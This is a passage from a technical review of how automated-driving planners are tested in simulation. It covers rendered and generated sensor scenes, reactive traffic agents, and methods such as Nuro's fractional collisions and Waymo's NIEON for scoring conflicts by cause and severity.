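Here s₁ is the score from the recorded view, sᵢ is the score from start point i, and dᵢ is the distance between that start point and the endpoint of the planner's first plan. The default setting is σ² = 0.1. With distances in metres, a start point half a metre from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of one at the endpoint, and a start point one metre away gets less than 1%, so only the nearest views count for much. Because the start points are 5 metres apart along the road, even the nearest may be up to about 2.5 metres ahead of or behind the endpoint.

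Each stage uses an extended version of NAVSIM's score, with penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights, and credit for keeping to the lane. A violation doesn't count if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalizing a planner for crossing a line to get round a stopped van, but it can also leave a real mistake unpenalized.

The researchers compared the results of 83 planners with those from eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89 (R² = 0.8), up from 0.83 (R² = 0.7) with a single stage. An average scenario needed 13 calls to the planner instead of 80. But reconstructing each scene beforehand took one to two hours, so the saving is large only when many planners use the same scenes.

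All 83 planners received perfect object lists and maps, so the correlation cannot show whether the rendered images are good enough. The researchers tested the images separately with one camera-based planner. When rendered images replaced real ones from the same positions, the planner's accuracy at labelling the scene fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. With images rendered from the shifted positions, labelling accuracy was almost the same (36.9), but the driving score dropped to 44.2. The researchers conclude that the planner was bad at recovering from deviations, and these figures make that more likely than a rendering problem. But the loss of labelling accuracy caused by rendering is too large to ignore in a test of perception.

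### Reconstructed scenes

Full closed-loop testing of camera-based software requires new images throughout the run. NVIDIA's NuRec produces them with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. NuRec adjusts the blobs until views from the recorded camera positions match the real images, and can then render views from other positions. Topan and colleagues also use NuRec to alter recorded encounters, for example by changing the ego vehicle's approach speed or adding a vehicle that blocks the view.

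AlpaSim uses NuRec by default and connects it to separate programs for the planner, traffic, vehicle control and physics, so developers can replace one without rebuilding the others. NVIDIA released the simulator with about 900 reconstructed 20-second scenes. AlpaSim runs in closed loop, but the other road users do not necessarily respond to the ego vehicle. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, notes that these road users follow their recorded trajectories on the competition track that uses NVIDIA's own dataset.

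Reconstruction works best near the recorded path. Further away, the renderer must draw surfaces that the cameras never captured, and the images show blur, gaps and faint duplicates of objects. NVIDIA's test protocol for AlpaSim therefore counts a collision or road departure only if the ego vehicle is within 4 metres of the recorded trajectory. A single lane change can cover most of that distance. The rule excludes many false failures, but also any real ones that occur beyond 4 metres.

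### Generated scenes

A world model here is a neural network that generates the next sensor images from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. It does not need a complete scene reconstruction. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model starts from one real image, a text description of conditions such as the weather, and a simple map with boxes for the road users. The simulator moves the ego vehicle and the boxes, and the model generates the resulting camera views.

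NVIDIA ran four planners in 501 scenes, using NuRec and then OmniDreams to supply the images. Both simulators ranked the planners in the same order by total collisions and road departures. The test compared one simulator with another, although NVIDIA calls the result direct evidence that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing planners. Three of the planners were the same model with four, two or one cameras, which should be easy to rank, and the fourth was built from OmniDreams.

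NVIDIA's stronger result comes from replaying identical drives through both simulators and comparing the videos with real footage. The two were about equally realistic near the recorded path, but farther away NuRec deteriorated quickly while OmniDreams remained much more stable. A realistic image can still be wrong. If the candidate moves out and the road beyond the van comes into view, the world model may show an empty lane or a parked car there. Either could look convincing, and the outcome of the test may then depend on something the model invented.

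Generated video also gets worse over time. OmniDreams's score on a standard measure of difference from real video, where lower is better, rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 between seconds 15 and 20. The model generates frames in batches, so NVIDIA limited the planners to one new plan every 0.533 seconds. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 6.4 metres in that time. OmniDreams also needs much more computing power than NuRec.

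According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Waymo's World Model, from February 2026, generates both camera and lidar data and accepts driving inputs, scene layouts and written prompts. Lidar data matters for testing Waymo's complete software because lidar is one of its main sensors. According to the same paper, Wayve's GAIA-2 lets users control the weather, other road users and the ego vehicle's motion.

### One planner with different renderings

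In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how much another vehicle's appearance can affect a test. They ran one fixed camera-based planner, GTRS-Dense, in nine scenes from a public Waymo dataset. In each scene they removed all moving road users except one vehicle. That vehicle cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood still facing the ego vehicle, with two settings for each manoeuvre. This gave 54 runs of 16 seconds each for every rendering method.

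Cameras on a normal drive often don't capture every side of a vehicle, so its reconstruction is incomplete. RECAST generates a complete 3D vehicle from a single recorded image to replace the incomplete one. The researchers also tried two other vehicle generators, TRELLIS and Asset Harvester, and two reconstruction methods for the scene itself, Street Gaussians and OmniRe.

| Scene reconstruction | Other vehicle | Runs without a collision | Average shortest predicted time to collision |
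|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | Original reconstruction | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 0.798 s |
| Street Gaussians | TRELLIS | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 2.115 s |
| Street Gaussians | Asset Harvester | 30 of 54 (55.6%) | 2.070 s |
| Street Gaussians | RECAST | 34 of 54 (63.0%) | 2.150 s |
| OmniRe | Original reconstruction | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 1.178 s |
| OmniRe | TRELLIS | 32 of 54 (59.3%) | 2.139 s |
| OmniRe | Asset Harvester | 33 of 54 (61.1%) | 2.119 s |

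The simulator used the same bounding boxes to detect collisions in every version of a scene, so the differences came from the planner's response to the images. With the Street Gaussians background, replacing the original vehicle with RECAST's raised the share of collision-free runs by 40.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26 to 56 points, but well above zero. The three vehicle generators produced similar results, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the value of showing a complete vehicle than for RECAST's advantage over the other generators.

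The higher figure may not be correct, because nobody ran the planner in the same situations on a road. The manoeuvres also exposed sides of the vehicles that the original cameras had missed, so the effect of rendering may be smaller in replays that stay close to the log. Even so, an engineer who saw only the first row could have worked for weeks to fix crashes that mostly disappeared once the other car was rendered properly. Rerunning failed segments with a second rendering method is a sensible check before changing the planner.

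### Matching the simulation to the claim

The most realistic simulator is often unnecessary. Topan and colleagues give the example of false emergency braking, where a car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Open-loop replay of recorded sensor data is enough to test for this, because the false trigger is already the failure and what follows does not need to be simulated. They say this takes orders of magnitude fewer resources than closed-loop simulation with realistic sensors. They recommend that kind of simulation for turns across traffic without a protected signal.

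The table applies the same reasoning to other claims. For each one, it lists the adequate method that takes the least effort, assuming the developer has checked the simulator against real driving.

| Claim under test | Cheapest adequate simulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake for obstacles that do not exist | Open-loop replay of raw sensor data | The false trigger is itself the failure |
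| New perception software still detects what the old version detected | Open-loop replay of raw sensor data | Both versions can process the same real images |
| A new planner is not obviously worse than the last one | NAVSIM-style simulation for a few seconds | It catches unsafe plans without rendering new images |
| The planner recovers after drifting slightly off course | Pseudo-simulation | The prepared views include small deviations |
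| The planner chooses safe gaps when perception is correct | Closed loop with object tracks and reactive agents | The result depends on both drivers' movements but not on images |
| The complete software turns safely across oncoming traffic | Closed loop with re-rendered sensor data and reactive agents | Perception, planning and other drivers' responses all affect the result |
| The complete software copes with snow or objects missing from the logs | Closed loop with generated sensor data | There is no suitable recording to reconstruct |
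| The software reacts in time on the car's own computer | Simulation connected to the vehicle's hardware | A data-centre computer may have different delays |

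## Modelling how other road users would have responded

A simulator that accurately reproduces the road and the ego vehicle's sensor data can still give the wrong result if it incorrectly models how other road users would have responded to the candidate planner. It can show a crash that would not have happened on the road, or miss one that would have.

### Pose divergence and false collisions

Suppose the expert drives at 12 metres per second and another car follows 8 metres behind at the same speed. In simulation, the candidate drives at 11 metres per second. Every second, the ego vehicle falls another metre behind its recorded position, and this gap is the pose divergence. In log replay, the follower keeps its recorded speed of 12 metres per second whatever the ego vehicle does, so it hits the ego vehicle after eight seconds.

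A real driver would have eased off the accelerator. Slowing at 0.2 metres per second squared for five seconds brings the follower down to 11 metres per second and shortens the gap by only 2.5 metres. Most cars slow faster than that when the driver lifts off.

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) also count differences in heading, speed and acceleration as pose divergence. They point out that log replay makes other drivers seem far more aggressive than they are, because replayed road users never change course in response to others.

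This kind of false collision is fairly easy to recognise, because the other car hits the ego vehicle from behind without braking and the candidate is driving more slowly than the expert did. But a rule that discards results far from the recorded path would not remove it, because the candidate is still on that path and only reaches each point later than the expert did.

### Failures that log replay hides

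Log replay can also make a planner look better than it is. Suppose the expert began merging into a faster lane at second two, and a driver in that lane slowed from 15 to 12 metres per second to make room. The candidate does not merge until second five. In log replay the other car still slows at second two, although nobody is merging yet. By second five it is about 9 metres further back than if it had held its speed, and the candidate merges safely into the gap the driver made for the expert.

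In a replay, a candidate planner may move into a gap that exists only because another car slowed down in the recording. On the road, that car might not have slowed down for the candidate. This kind of failure is harder to find than a false collision, because the run ends without a crash and nobody has a reason to review it. An engineer can look for such failures by rerunning the segment with the other car holding its speed until the candidate gives it a reason to slow down.

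Training a planner in log replay can give it the same weakness. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that the planner may learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to appear instead of learning to negotiate for space.

### Car-following rules

The simplest reactive agents start from the recording and then follow a fixed rule. nuPlan uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula from 2000. As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, each simulated car begins with its recorded position and speed, then follows the centre of its lane. IDM sets its acceleration at every step:

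acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

- v is the car's speed and v₀ the speed its driver would like to reach.
- s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing.
- s₀ is the smallest acceptable gap at a standstill, and T is the time gap the driver wants to keep.
- a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable deceleration.

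On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. In traffic, it brakes when the actual gap s falls below the desired gap s\*.

The rule removes the false collision in the worked example, but it makes the follower brake too hard. Assume a desired speed of 15 metres per second, a time gap of 1 second, a minimum gap of 2 metres, and values of 1 and 1.5 metres per second squared for a and b. When the candidate drives at 11 metres per second, the follower brakes at 5.0 metres per second squared, 25 times as hard as needed. The recorded driver was following more closely than these settings allow, so the follower would brake at 2.5 metres per second squared and depart from the recording even if the candidate matched the expert's speed exactly.

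A test in *nuPlan-R* (2025) suggests that the effect is large. When the ego vehicle repeated the expert's recorded drive in a set of random scenarios, it scored 75.86 out of 100 among IDM agents and 94.25 among agents trained on data. The ego vehicle could not react to anything during replay, so the lower score probably means that the IDM agents got in the way of drives that had gone well on the road.

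IDM also has no steering, lane changes, reaction time or lapses of attention, and it doesn't apply to pedestrians. An IDM car responds only to the vehicle ahead in its lane, so at a junction it may ignore a car crossing its path. *nuPlan-R* shows one such case, in which an IDM car always forces its way through while a learned agent yields. Montali and colleagues call IDM agents "overly accommodating and reactive", which fits their behaviour in a queue but not at that junction.

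Replacing log replay with IDM affects some planners much more than others. *MDG* (2025) reports that the score of Diffusion Planner, which learned from human driving, fell from 89.87 to 82.80 on one nuPlan test set. The score of the rule-based planner PDM fell only from 92.84 to 92.12. *CaRL* (2025) reports the same difficulty for other planners trained by imitation and notes that their training included only non-reactive traffic. PDM also has an advantage because it uses IDM to generate its plans, so the simulated drivers behave much as those plans assume.

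### Learned agents

Developers can control the other road users with a neural network trained on recorded traffic instead of a hand-written rule. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes SMART, a model that builds each road user's path from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. The simulator carries out the chosen movements and updates the scene, and the model then chooses the next ones. The simulated road users can change lanes and give way because the drivers in the training data did so.

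Montali and colleagues set up a public competition to measure how realistic such agents are. Each model receives about a second of recorded motion and a map, then simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. A model scores well if it assigns a high probability to what really happened. They chose this approach partly because a low collision rate is weak evidence of realism. A model that kept every car stationary would have no collisions.

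The choice of agents can change which planner scores higher. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, *nuPlan-R* reports that PDM beats Diffusion Planner by 75.19 to 68.83 with IDM agents but loses by 67.33 to 75.70 with learned agents. The learned agents are probably more realistic, but like Diffusion Planner they are diffusion models, which generate motion by gradually removing random noise, so Diffusion Planner may benefit from traffic that resembles its own driving.

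The same planner's collision rate can also vary widely between two sets of learned agents. *AutoWorld* (2026) tested a rule-based planner in traffic from two models, Nexus and the paper's own AutoWorld. The planner's collision rate with other road users was 34.51% among Nexus agents and 10.48% among AutoWorld agents. With a learned planner, the rates were 38.29% and 13.05%. Changing the agents affected the result far more than changing the planner did. A collision rate from learned traffic therefore means little until the developer has compared the agents with real drivers.

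### SimNet and the planner that would not start

An early experiment shows that reactive agents can correct errors in log replay but also introduce their own. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained traffic agents on 1,000 hours of logs from vehicles owned by the ride-hailing company Lyft. For each road user, a neural network predicted the next steering angle and speed from a top-down image of the surroundings.

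To check whether SimNet's agents reacted, the researchers placed a stationary car in front of a moving one. The agents avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, while the replayed cars always crashed. However, even when the ego vehicle followed its recorded path exactly, the agents were on average 2.99 metres from the real road users' recorded positions after five seconds.

Bergamini and colleagues then tested a planner, which had learned by imitating human drivers, in both kinds of traffic. The table gives the number of collisions and "passiveness" errors, such as failing to start at a green light.

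| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness | 32 | 124 |

Nearly all the rear collisions disappeared, but not all of them had been false alarms. In some, the ego vehicle was driving slightly slower than the expert and the replayed car behind did not adjust, as in the worked example. In others, the planner failed to move off at a green light and the replayed car drove into the ego vehicle. Those collisions were unrealistic, but they resulted from a real mistake, which an engineer would have missed by dismissing every rear collision in log replay as an artefact.

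Passiveness errors rose by 92, while rear collisions fell by only 58, so at least 34 of the new errors must have had another cause. Looking at individual scenes, the researchers found that the planner would not start at a junction if the cars around it were standing still, because it had learned to treat their movement as its signal to go. In log replay, the neighbouring cars moved off at the recorded time, so the planner got its signal and appeared to drive normally. In SimNet, a car waiting behind the ego vehicle stayed where it was, as a real driver would, and the planner kept waiting too.

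The figure of 124 may still be too high. SimNet's agents had also learned by imitation, and the researchers confirmed that the agents shared the planner's flaw. Some of the errors could therefore be standoffs in which simulated cars waited for one another. Human drivers in the next lane would have moved off, and the planner would have followed. The flaw is still real, because a car at the front of a queue often has no other car to copy.

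### ReactSim-Bench

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that researchers still mostly judge traffic models by their distance from recorded paths, although this correlates poorly with closed-loop performance. It adds that the results of closed-loop benchmarks depend on how the ego vehicle behaves. In Waymo's competition, for example, each model controls the ego vehicle as well as the surrounding traffic, so it can coordinate them to avoid a crash. A traffic model cannot do this when a developer tests a candidate planner, because the planner controls the ego vehicle and may do something the model did not predict.

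In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) test that situation directly. They took nuPlan scenes with other vehicles nearby and ran Diffusion Planner 16 times in each, without its route information, to produce varied paths. Automatic filters removed paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, exceeded the limits of vehicle motion or caused little interaction. People then checked the remaining paths.

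The final set has 2,636 scenarios. In 937 the ego vehicle mainly differs from the expert in speed, in 900 it takes a different position across the road, and in 799 it goes in a different direction. In log replay, the ego vehicle collided with at least one other road user in 83.46% of scenarios, even though the reviewers had kept only scenarios in which other road users could avoid the conflict by driving reasonably.

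The researchers ran six learned models on this set. The table gives the average number of collisions with the ego vehicle per scenario, counting only those where the other vehicle was at fault. It also shows how far the simulated paths were from the recorded ones when the model controlled every vehicle, and how often the agents' acceleration or braking exceeded 6 metres per second squared in the reaction test.

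| Traffic model | At-fault collisions per scenario | Distance from recording (m) | Extreme acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.983 | 0 by definition | 0.16% |
| CTG | 0.620 | 1.94 | 10.87% |
| VBD | 0.228 | 1.16 | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.146 | 2.55 | 0.64% |
| CATK | 0.143 | 0.80 | 10.25% |
| SMART | 0.142 | 0.80 | 9.74% |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.83 | 3.23% |

Every learned model reacted better than log replay, but even the best caused about one avoidable collision in every seven scenarios. In one example, the ego vehicle joins a main road earlier than the expert did. CATK's agent slows down too little and hits it, while CTG's agent stays close to its recorded path and hardly responds. SMART's collision count was 11 times higher than when it also controlled the ego vehicle. These scenarios are much harder than an average segment, so the rates don't apply to ordinary replay,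 but they show that a crash caused by a learned agent needs as much checking as one caused by a replayed car.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic agents are not necessarily better at reacting. MTR is their strongest example, because its paths were furthest from the recordings but it had almost as few collisions as the best models. In their other example, CATK was more realistic than SMART but reacted slightly worse. This is weak evidence, because the difference amounts to about two collisions in the whole set. The three models closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions, so realism still seems to help, though it does not guarantee better reactions.

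A low collision count can also make a traffic model look better than it is. SMART and CATK exceeded the acceleration limit in about a tenth of their time steps, so some of their agents may have avoided crashes by braking harder than most real drivers would. VBD almost never exceeded the limit but had more collisions, so developers comparing traffic models need both figures.

Most of the models produced fewer collisions when the agents chose a new path more than once a second, because the agents could react sooner to the ego vehicle. But frequent replanning can let small prediction errors build up, so the best rate differs between models.

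### Mixing replayed and reactive traffic

A simulator can keep most of the recording and make only some road users reactive. One option is to preserve a car's recorded path and simulate only its speed, which SimNet allows. This keeps the driver's real choice of lane and turn, but the car still can't swerve. Another option is to replay each car until the ego vehicle comes close, then switch that car to a reactive model. If it then brakes, a car still replaying its log may hit it from behind, so switching can create new false collisions.

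Yadav and Meisen trained a motion model on a half-and-half mixture of log replay and reactive traffic. When it chose a new path every second, the model collided in 2.00% of test runs, compared with 2.10% after fully reactive training and 2.24% after training on log replay alone. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, which was about 0.15 percentage points. The researchers suggest that replayed cars helped because simulated ones can drift or become passive over several seconds. All test runs used log replay, because with reactive agents the score would also have depended on the quality of the traffic model. The experiment is therefore evidence mainly about training planners rather than evaluating them.

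*REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner of the same name, which follows driving rules written by a language model. Cui and colleagues first tested it in log replay on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They then repeated the test, but switched recorded vehicles within 50 metres to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) once those vehicles began to interact with the ego vehicle.

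After the switch to reactive traffic, REINS's collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94%, and that of Plan-R1, a competing planner, rose from 12.78% to 15.36%. The rates should have fallen if log replay mainly produced false collisions. Cui and colleagues do not say what caused the extra collisions. Some may be real failures that log replay had hidden. Others could come from IDM. Cars under IDM do not change lanes, so a driver who moved out of the candidate's way in the recording would stay in front of it in the simulation. A car ahead may also brake harder than the real driver did, leaving the candidate less room. Making traffic reactive can therefore add collisions as well as remove false ones, and a higher collision rate after the change does not prove that the new simulation is wrong.

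### Choosing agents, and the risk of courteous ones

Log replay is the most accurate choice while the candidate stays close to the expert's position and speed, because the other road users then behave as real people did. IDM is adequate for checking whether a car behind had room to slow down. Merges, junctions and narrow streets require agents that can give way or refuse to, which in practice means learned ones. If two traffic models give different results for a segment, the result depends on an assumption about human behaviour, and an engineer should review it before anyone counts it as a pass or a failure.

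The developer can check the agents by simulating an approved planner among them on roads where it has already driven many miles. If the planner crashes far more often in simulation than it did on the road, the agents probably behave unrealistically. If it crashes far less often, they may yield too readily.

Making simulated agents too polite is the more dangerous error because it makes a bad planner look safe. In the delivery-van example, an agent that brakes the moment the candidate pulls out can avoid the crash by decelerating at 1 metre per second squared, half of what a human who reacts after 1.5 seconds would need. The results then show no collision, and the cut-in looks harmless. If engineers tune the planner against the same agents, it may learn to push into small gaps because the agents always make room.

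A collision count does not measure how much the candidate relied on other road users to avoid collisions, so the simulator should also record this, for example by calculating the braking that a driver with a realistic reaction time would have needed. Rerunning segments with some agents that respond late or do not give way also helps, because a planner that is safe only when everyone else cooperates will then start to fail.

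## Scoring a simulated conflict: cause, severity and probability

A simulator registers a collision when the boxes that represent two road users overlap. The overlap alone is not enough to judge the planner. It can represent anything from a touch at walking pace to a fatal crash, and the other road user may have caused it or may have been a replayed car that could not brake in response. Even a reactive agent gives only one response per run, whereas real drivers differ in how soon and how hard they brake.

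*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used by Nuro, a Californian developer of automated driving systems. The method simulates a range of human responses to the same conflict and expresses the result as a fraction of a collision. If a candidate planner pulls out in front of another car, a score of 0.2 means that about one in five attentive drivers in that car would have crashed.

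### From an overlap to a fraction of a collision

The software first sorts the conflict into one of 32 types. Nuro created these types by subdividing the US road-safety agency's crash categories. One sideswipe category, for example, became separate types for pulling out, changing lanes, merging and cutting in. The type determines which reaction data apply, because people react differently in different conflicts.

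The next step is to label one road user the initiator and the other the responder, as in Waymo's study of fatal crashes. If a car brakes for no reason and the car behind runs into it, the front car is the initiator.

The software then looks for the point of reaction, the earliest moment when the responder could have recognised the conflict. Reaction time is measured from this point, so the point must be defined the same way as in the reaction data. Some studies start timing when the driver can see the problem, and others when an all-knowing observer would see it. In the latter studies, a driver who picked up an earlier cue can have a negative reaction time. Nuro uses fixed rules to set the conflict type and the point of reaction, and people check the results.

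Once it reacts, the simulated responder behaves like a sober, attentive driver. The software repeats the conflict, varying the responder's reaction time, how hard it brakes and how quickly the braking builds up. The distributions of these values differ for trucks, cars and bicycles. Nuro models inattentive drivers separately.

Where a response still ends in contact between two vehicles, the software calculates each one's change in speed, or delta-v. This indicates the likely harm better than the speed at contact does. If a vehicle of mass m₁ hits a stationary one of mass m₂ at speed u and they stay together, the struck vehicle's delta-v is:

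Δv = u · m₁ / (m₁ + m₂)

Nuro's own calculation also accounts for the angle and location of the impact, and sorts the collision into one of three classes. For pedestrians and cyclists, Nuro uses the speed at contact instead, with lower thresholds.

| Class | Two vehicles: delta-v | Pedestrian or cyclist: contact speed |
|---|---|---|
| L2, property damage or minor contact | Below 6 mph | Below 5 mph |
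| L1, injury level | 6 to 20 mph | 5 to 15 mph |
| L0, severe injury level | Above 20 mph | Above 15 mph |

An L1 collision doesn't necessarily injure anyone. Roy-Singh and colleagues match it roughly to class S1 in ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. Class S1 begins at a 10% probability of at least a minor injury.

Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the responses that lead to each class. Summing the resulting fractions across conflicts gives an estimate of the number of collisions in a set of replayed miles.

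### A worked example

Suppose a candidate planner stops in its lane for no reason. At the point of reaction, the car behind is 35 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. Its driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a reaction time of t seconds. The speed at contact, v, follows from:

v² = 15² − 2 · 6 · (35 − 15t)

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops in time. The table uses three possible reaction times and assumes that the two cars have equal mass and stay together after the impact, so each car's delta-v is half the contact speed.

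| Reaction time | Probability | Distance left for braking | Contact speed | Delta-v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.5 | 23 m | None | None | Stops about 4 m short |
| 1.2 s | 0.3 | 17 m | 4.6 m/s | 2.3 m/s (5.1 mph) | L2 |
| 1.5 s | 0.2 | 12.5 m | 8.7 m/s | 4.3 m/s (9.7 mph) | L1 |

The stop therefore scores 0.3 minor collisions and 0.2 injury-level collisions. Log replay would have counted one collision at 15 metres per second.

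Small changes in the assumptions can change the score substantially. If an engineer sets the point of reaction a tenth of a second later, the driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react hits the candidate's car at 6.2 metres per second, which gives it a delta-v of 7 mph. The score is then 0.5 injury-level collisions and no minor ones. If the following vehicle weighs four times as much as the candidate's car and brakes equally well, the 1.2-second reaction gives the car a delta-v of 8 mph, also above the limit.

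Part of this jump comes from sorting impacts into classes. An engineer who also keeps the underlying delta-v can see that the change from 5.1 to 7 mph is modest.

### How well the scores match real crashes

Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the method on real conflicts between human drivers. Some came from SHRP2, a study in which volunteers drove cars fitted with recording equipment. The researchers selected 17 collisions and 65 near misses from the 33 suitable collisions and 497 near misses recorded over nearly 8 million miles. The other conflicts came from the company Nexar's dashboard-camera videos. As a control, the researchers calculated what would have happened if the responder had never braked after the point of reaction.

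| Scenes | Real collisions | Nuro's estimate | If the responder never braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, 17 collisions | 17 | 12.60 | 17 |
| SHRP2, 65 near misses | 0 | 4.56 | 17 |
| SHRP2, total | 17 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Dashcam, 131 collisions | 131 | 72.33 | 131 |
| Dashcam, 37 near misses | 0 | 6.41 | 10 |
| Dashcam, total | 131 | 78.74 | 141 |

The estimated total of collisions for SHRP2 is within 1% of the real number, but only because two errors cancel. The method estimated 4.4 too few collisions in the scenes that ended in a crash and 4.6 too many in the near misses.

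A driver who crashed probably reacted more slowly than most people would have, and a driver who escaped probably reacted faster. These differences should even out over an unbiased sample of driving. But the researchers chose these 82 scenes, aiming for a representative range of responders, and the total depends on the mix they chose. SHRP2 had about 15 near misses for every collision, while the selection had fewer than four. If the average scores from the selected scenes applied to all 33 collisions and 497 near misses, the estimate would be about 59 collisions instead of 33. That is not a better estimate, because the selected near misses may have been closer to collisions than the rest. Still, the original estimate's agreement within 1% is weak evidence of accuracy.

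The method estimated the severity of collisions less accurately than their total number. It estimated 14.0 collisions at injury level or above, compared with an actual 10, and 3.2 minor ones, compared with an actual 7. The near misses were also an easy test, because 48 of the 65 would have ended without contact even if the responder had never braked. The outcome the method rated most likely was the real one in 91% of the SHRP2 scenes, while guessing "no collision" every time would have been right in 79%.

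On the dashcam videos, the estimate was 40% too low, and the control without any braking was much closer. Roy-Singh and colleagues partly attribute this to the high proportion of crashes in the videos they bought. That is reasonable, since many drivers in a collection of crashes will have reacted late or not at all, and the model assumes attentive drivers. About 17% of the dashcam scenes were also poorly reconstructed, and roughly a tenth of the others failed basic checks, for example because the simulated vehicles were too small or the point of reaction was wrong.

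These tests support using fractional collisions to prioritize conflicts, but they are not enough to show that a sum of 2 means two real crashes. To show that, Nuro would need to test the method on a large, random sample of human driving, which Roy-Singh and colleagues also describe as the ideal.

### A quarter of a million replayed miles

Nuro then replayed 250,000 miles of logs from its test fleet with one release of its driving software. When the software started a conflict, the human model estimated whether the other driver would have avoided a crash. When someone else started the conflict, the same model simulated a human responding in the software's place, as a benchmark.

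The replay contained 376 usable conflicts that others had started. In 13 of them (3.5%), the modelled humans had a better expected outcome than Nuro's software. In one of these, a car cut in almost alongside the ego vehicle, which was travelling at 35 mph. The software steered away and slowed moderately but still had a minor collision. Of the modelled humans, 56% avoided contact, 38% had a minor collision and 6% had an injury-level collision. This result is useful to engineers because it shows that a better response was realistic.

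The paper's abstract describes the other 96% as conflicts in which the system reduced the collision risk. That may be too generous, since this group would also include conflicts in which both the software and the modelled humans avoided a crash. Many of the 376 conflicts were harsher than real traffic because pose divergence had put the ego vehicle where the recorded driver did not expect a car.

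Nuro's software started six conflicts with other vehicles that scored above zero. Together they amounted to an expected 0.4 injury-level and 1.7 property-damage collisions, with none in the most severe class. In one example, traffic had stopped for a school bus, which gave the ego vehicle room to turn right, but it stopped unnecessarily after entering the lane. The replayed car behind did not react, and the simulator flagged a conflict. Under the human model, the chance of no collision was 91.5% and the chance of an injury-level collision was 8.5%.

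Roy-Singh and colleagues consider a real collision unlikely over that mileage, even though the six scores add up to 2.1. The scores are probably too high, because a replayed car can speed up between the point of reaction and the moment its simulated driver brakes. Nuro accepts this to avoid missing defects. The model also overestimated the risk in six conflicts with cyclists, because its simulated riders brake but never steer, and a slight swerve might have been enough to avoid a collision.

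An error in the human model has opposite effects in its two roles. If the modelled humans react too slowly, conflicts that the software starts look more dangerous than they are, but the software's responses to other people's mistakes look better because they are compared with those slow reactions.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much when Nuro's software replaces the responder in reconstructed scenes. In 205 scenes from SHRP2 and Nexar, the software had 26 collisions and the original drivers had 103, about four times as many. But many of those scenes were included because the driver had crashed. Modelled humans had 68.4 collisions in the same scenes, 2.6 times as many as the software.

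### Which human should the planner be compared with?

The average driver is a poor standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo instead built a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2022) describes it as an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

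Simpler models give every driver the same reaction time, as a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping does. Scanlon and colleagues object that people react sooner when a conflict develops quickly, so no single reaction time suits every situation. They add that a distribution of reaction times has the same weakness if it comes from conflicts with different speeds and distances. This also applies to Nuro's method, although its separate distributions for different types of conflict reduce the problem.

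NIEON's response time depends on how the situation develops. An analyst marks when the other road user's behaviour first becomes surprising and when the evidence of a conflict is complete. A statistical model then predicts the response time from the interval between those two moments. Once the response time has passed, the simulated driver brakes, with deceleration rising by 30 m/s² per second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The researchers also simulate swerves to either side.

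The score depends on the assumed braking strength. In the worked example, a driver who brakes like NIEON after 1.2 seconds stops in time. The driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds still has an injury-level collision, so the total score falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Scanlon and colleagues compared NIEON with Waymo's system in 16 conflicts from the reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%. Sixteen conflicts are too few to establish a general advantage, especially with a difference of only two avoided collisions.

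The comparison also covers only the emergency. NIEON takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's system had when the conflict began. If a planner approaches a blind junction too fast, the simulated human starts from the same speed and may crash as well. The planner then matches the benchmark even though a careful driver would have slowed down earlier.

Waymo (2022) also built a set of tests around such emergencies, including a vehicle running a red light and a car suddenly changing lanes, to compare how well its system and humans avoid crashes.

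### Waymo's Reference Driver

NIEON's successor simulates the driver's whole response instead of only its timing. Waymo (2026) calls it the Reference Driver, or ReD, and uses it to assess how well its system avoids crashes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), a team from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, published the underlying research in *Nature Communications* as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*.

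The name "active inference" refers to a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep what they experience close to what they expect and prefer. The model applies it in a repeating cycle:

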